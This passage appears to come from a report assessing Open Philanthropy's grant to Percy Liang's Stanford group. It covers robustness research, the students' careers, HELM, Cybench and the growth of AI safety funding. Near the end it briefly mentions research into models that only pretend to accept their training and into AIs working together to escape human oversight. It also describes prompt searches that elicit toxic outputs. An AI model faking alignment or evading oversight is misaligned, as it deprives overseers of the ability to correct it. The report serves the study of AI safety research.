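Group DRO beat standard training on only one of the ten datasets, CivilComments, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. On iWildCam it lowered the score from 31.0 to 23.9. Two other methods, which try to make a model's features behave alike across hospitals or cameras, did little better overall. Group DRO's limited success makes sense because it protects against any new mixture of the groups in the training data, and a hospital with its own staining method is not a mixture of the old hospitals.

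WILDS does not show how common such failures are, because its creators chose datasets on which accuracy dropped. In one dataset they tried but left out, models had to name the kinds of objects in pictures taken from cars. A model trained on pictures from New York scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California. Another, trained on pictures from all times of day, did slightly better on a test set without daytime pictures. Other researchers had found larger drops on the same driving data with harder tasks, such as drawing a box around each car, so the size of the drop depends on the task as well as the data.

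Models sometimes perform worse on certain groups for reasons other than a difference between training and test data. In records of police stops in New York, models performed worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, even though these groups made up more than 90% of the data. Training a model only on those groups did not help. Koh and colleagues suggest that biased policing had made these records noisier, which no change to the training algorithm would fix.

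### Knowing when to abstain

It would help if models could signal when they are likely to fail on unfamiliar data. This was the grant's topic of "knowing what you don't know", and part of the work concerned calibration. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), Ananya Kumar, Percy Liang and Tengyu Ma showed that popular ways of correcting a model's confidence work less well than reported. These methods adjust the confidence using a smooth curve, which can produce too many different values to check each one against data. An older method sorts predictions into bins and replaces each confidence value with the share of correct answers in its bin, which is easy to check but needs more data. Their method fits the curve first and then bins its output. On two standard image datasets, it had 35% lower calibration error than binning alone.

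A calibrated model may still be badly overconfident after a shift, because the correction relies on data like the old data. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Amita Kamath, Robin Jia and Percy Liang trained a question-answering model on one dataset and tested it on a mixture of familiar questions and questions from other datasets. When the model used its own confidence to decide whether to answer, it could answer 48% of the questions while keeping 80% of its answers right. They then trained a second, small model to predict when the first would be wrong, using some unfamiliar questions from a different source than the test. This raised the share answered to 56%. The method gives no guarantee, unlike the group's earlier system for geography questions, which answered only when every possible reading agreed. But it works with a neural network, and the result shows that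 training on some unfamiliar data helps even when later unfamiliar data are different.

### Have large pretrained models closed the gap?

By the early 2020s, developers usually started with a network that had already learned general features from a huge dataset and fine-tuned it, which means training it further on their own task. In *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Liang and Ma, with Aditi Raghunathan and Robbie Jones, compared fine-tuning the whole network with training only its last layer. Across ten datasets, fine-tuning the whole network was about 2 points more accurate on familiar data but about 7 points less accurate on shifted data. The last layer starts out random, and while it is still wrong, training alters the good features in the layers beneath it to fit the new examples. Training the last layer first and then the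 whole network avoided most of the damage.

Larger models have not removed the problem either. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match images with text, without further training. They ranked the models by size and by accuracy and measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The agreement was 0.68 for ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. It was 0.48 for the worst group on CelebA, which has one spurious correlation, and 0.05 on UrbanCars, where images of city and country cars can contain two misleading clues at once, such as a city street and a traffic light around a country car.

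When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones averaged 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower on the UrbanCars group where they did worst. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31%, 74% and 86% on UrbanCars.

The training data mattered more. Models trained on one carefully filtered set of about two billion images averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group, while those trained on an unfiltered set of similar size averaged 54.1%. On CelebA, models trained on the best filtered set averaged 86.2% on the worst group, close to what Group DRO achieved in 2019 with a group label for every training image. The tests are not identical, but good pretraining data seem to have narrowed the simpler gap. The largest model had 3.6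 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's much larger chatbots.

Group DRO is now used mainly as a baseline. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares a new method with it and describes Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments as widely adopted benchmarks. CivilComments was the only WILDS dataset on which group DRO had helped. Researchers also use Waterbirds to test newer models. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the four Waterbirds groups to test whether a method can make CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, ignore the background.

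## What did the grant change for academic safety research?

The grant helped pay for much of the group's best-known work on robustness. Several students who did that work became professors, and Open Philanthropy then funded them directly. It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without the grant, because the group had many other funders and several of its leading students had their own fellowships.

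### What the money paid for

Paper acknowledgments are the best public record of how Liang's group used the grant. Raghunathan and colleagues credited Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute with partial support for their second certificate paper, which covered networks with many layers. Sagawa and colleagues credited Open Philanthropy and the Toyota Research Institute for Group DRO. Koh and colleagues credited Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation for WILDS, and thanked about 15 other backers, including Amazon and the US Army's research office. Open Philanthropy supported the 2019 work on unlabelled images through both Liang's award and a fellowship for Raghunathan.

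Some of the group's main results predate the grant, which began in July 2017. Koh and Liang released their paper on influence functions in March of that year, and Selsam and colleagues released Certigrad in June.

The acknowledgements don't give amounts, so it isn't possible to work out Open Philanthropy's share of any paper's funding. They do show that the students had other support. Steinhardt held fellowships from the Hertz Foundation and the National Science Foundation, Sagawa held one from Stanford, and Koh held one from Facebook. These fellowships usually cover a student's salary, so some of these students would probably have been in the group without the grant, though perhaps working on something else.

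### What became of the four topics

Two of the four topics Liang proposed in 2017 led to a steady series of papers. The work on adversarial attacks led to the certificates for images and text, and the work on "knowing what you don't know" led to the papers on calibration and on declining to answer.

The other two led to less. The main result on verifying code was Certigrad, which predates the grant. Selsam and Liang next worked on NeuroSAT (2018), a neural network that learns to solve logic problems, which is closer to the reverse of using logic to check a learning system.

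The result closest to Liang's proposal on natural language was *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (2018), by Braden Hancock, Liang and colleagues. They asked people to explain each label in a sentence, and a program turned the explanations into simple rules that labelled many more examples. On three tasks, people could train a classifier 5 to 100 times faster this way than by giving labels alone. But the method taught categories, whereas Liang had proposed a dialogue in which a person tells a machine what to aim for. People now routinely give AI systems goals in plain English, but that ability came mainly from companies training large language models, and there is little reason to credit the grant for it.

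Group DRO and WILDS both study distribution shift, which was not one of the four listed topics. The subject was close to Liang's earlier project for the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy had deliberately left the agenda open. If the foundation had held the group to the list, it might have missed two of the results that other researchers use most.

### Where the students went

Several of the group's students became academics, as Open Philanthropy had hoped, and the foundation kept funding them.

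Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley. In December 2019 he received $1,111,000 over three years to pay students to work on robustness, learning human values and combining different people's preferences, according to *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* by Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. Open Philanthropy gave $87,829 for Raghunathan's postdoctoral research at Berkeley. After Raghunathan became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, Open Philanthropy added $343,235 over three years for research on adversarial examples. Robin Jia, who led the work on word substitutions, moved to the University of Southern California and received $320,000 over three years from Open Philanthropy. These awards total about $1.86 million, more than Liang's original grant.

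Koh became a professor at the University of Washington, and Tatsunori Hashimoto, who co-wrote the Group DRO paper, became one at Stanford. Open Philanthropy gave $880,000 for a large experiment at Stanford on whether AI agents can produce good ideas for machine learning research.

Some of this group began working on problems closer to the risks that worried the foundation. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023), Erik Jones, Anca Dragan, Raghunathan and Steinhardt searched for prompts that make a language model produce a specified kind of bad output, such as a toxic reply to a harmless-looking prompt. This extended the earlier search for adversarial examples to text generators. In 2024 Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining AI systems.

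Others went to work on making AI more capable. OpenAI listed Ananya Kumar, who led the calibration work, and Daniel Selsam among the contributors to o1, its 2024 model that reasons at length before answering. A funder worried about powerful AI might not count that as a success, although safety-minded staff may do some good inside such a company.

The grant was also not the only reason people stayed in safety. In 2016, Steinhardt co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read research agenda. The same foundation paid for both the training and many of the later projects, so its later awards show that it still thought well of these researchers, but are not an independent judgement of their work.

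### From robustness to measuring language models

Liang's interests changed during the grant. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models* describes a podcast in which Liang and another scholar discussed being "weirded out" by it. In 2021 he became director of the new Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

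These models also changed what a university group could usefully do. Group DRO and certified training both change how a model learns, but by 2021 companies were training the most capable models, at a cost few universities could meet, and often keeping the details secret. Academics could still test the finished models from outside or try to build open ones.

CRFM did the first of these with Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, or HELM, in November 2022. Stanford HAI explained that nobody compared the many existing language models on a common standard. Until then, developers had tested the average model on only 18% of HELM's core scenarios, such as answering questions or summarising news. Liang's team ran 30 models on nearly all of them and measured accuracy, calibration, robustness and four other qualities. To measure robustness, they made small edits to the inputs, such as adding typing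 errors, and scored each model on its worst result. Like the earlier work, HELM focused on worst cases, but it measured the problem without trying to fix it. CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists later versions for medical tasks and models that process sound.

Open Philanthropy's funding shifted in the same way. Its $1.5 million renewal in November 2021 was for AI safety and alignment research in general. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Language Model Evaluations* dates a further $250,000 for HELM to April 2023, and Open Philanthropy said this would pay for one more engineer. Open Philanthropy then made the largest award, $2,937,000 for a benchmark of how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. Together with the first grant and the planning grant, these awards total about $6 million for projects led by Liang.

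A benchmark can go out of date quickly. In August 2024, Liang's group and collaborators released Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from four hacking competitions. At first, the best agents without hints could solve only tasks that human teams had finished within 11 minutes. By early 2026, Anthropic had reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all the tasks, given repeated attempts. A test like this can show when models have gained a dangerous ability, but developers then need a harder test.

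Liang's other main project is to make the models themselves more open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which he co-wrote, scored companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the new edition also added criteria and companies. Liang's response is Marin, a project that trains models in public and shares its data, code and experiments, including failed ones. He presented it in a talk, *Marin* (2026), at a leading machine learning conference in April.

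His Stanford University profile now lists robustness among the topics he worked on in the past. He has not dropped the topic entirely, since Imbue's *Percy Liang, Stanford* (2024) included making foundation models more robust among his current interests. He also asks on his own Stanford University page how to trace a model's predictions back to its training data, the question influence functions were meant to answer.

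People who worry about catastrophic risks disagree about whether open development helps. Outside researchers need to see a model's data and training to study how it learned an unwanted behavior. But anyone who can download a model can also remove its safeguards, which matters more as open models become more capable.

### How it compares with other grants

Liang's award was an early and large example of the kind of grant Open Philanthropy later made at several universities. Dan Boneh and his student Florian Tramèr, also at Stanford, received a smaller grant of $100,000 for work on machine learning security. Open Philanthropy called this grant "a small nudge" to move the field in a direction it liked, and expected excellent work in the area to be very important for AI safety.

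Open Philanthropy also gave $330,000 each to Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, whose certificates had competed with the Stanford group's, and Dawn Song of Berkeley. It backed Dimitris Tsipras at Stanford, who later worked on HELM, and Ludwig Schmidt at the University of Washington as well.

| Lead researcher | University | Total | Years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | Berkeley | $1,111,000 | 3 | $370,000 |
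| Liang (2017) | Stanford | $1,337,600 | 4 | $334,000 |
| Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | 3 | $243,000 |
| Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | 3 | $114,000 |
| Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | 3 | $110,000 |
| Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | 3 | $110,000 |
| Song | Berkeley | $330,000 | 3 | $110,000 |
| Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | 3 | $107,000 |

By 2025, Open Philanthropy was seeking different research. *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, including start-up money for new professors. Most of its 21 research areas concerned language models, with topics such as models that only pretend to accept their training and tests of whether AIs could work together to escape human oversight. According to Longterm Wiki's *Grant*, one academic award that year gave two Carnegie Mellon professors $584,108 over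 two years to develop reliable ways of removing knowledge from a model. That is about $290,000 a year, close to what Liang received in 2017.

Total funding has grown far more than that. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. These figures cover much more than universities, and the biggest recent awards went to independent organisations. One of them, a new group called Resolution, received $160 million, about 120 times Liang's first grant.

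The foundation also decides faster now. Twelve days after first discussing the idea, it approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. In 2017, about two months passed between Liang's planning grant and the main award.

### Was it a good use of the money?

Liang was already a prizewinning researcher at a rich university in 2017, and the long list of backers for WILDS suggests that he could have found money elsewhere. But those backers might not have paid for the same work or shared Open Philanthropy's aim of drawing students into AI safety.

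The sceptic also questions the research's relevance. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued that much of the research on tiny changes to images did not match what real attackers would do. The link to catastrophic risk is even weaker, because the foundation worries most about systems that pursue the wrong goal. In its 2025 call for research, the foundation asks for inputs that lead an AI agent into "competent, goal-directed behavior" that its developers tried to prevent. It also concedes that adversarial training, the standard defence from the earlier research, has not produced agents that reliably avoid misaligned goals.

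Still, the same call lists adversarial testing first among its research areas, and people trained in robustness were well prepared to do it. They have also gained influence. Kolter, for example, became chair of OpenAI's safety and security committee in 2024. His appointment supports the claim that such grants helped safety research gain standing, but he was already an established professor when Open Philanthropy funded him.

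Open Philanthropy's decision to renew the grant is the main evidence of how it judged the results. It had made renewal depend on its advisors' evaluation, so the advisors were presumably satisfied with the first four years. In its short announcement, Open Philanthropy gave no reasons for renewing, but said it hoped the new money would speed up technical progress and bring younger researchers into alignment.
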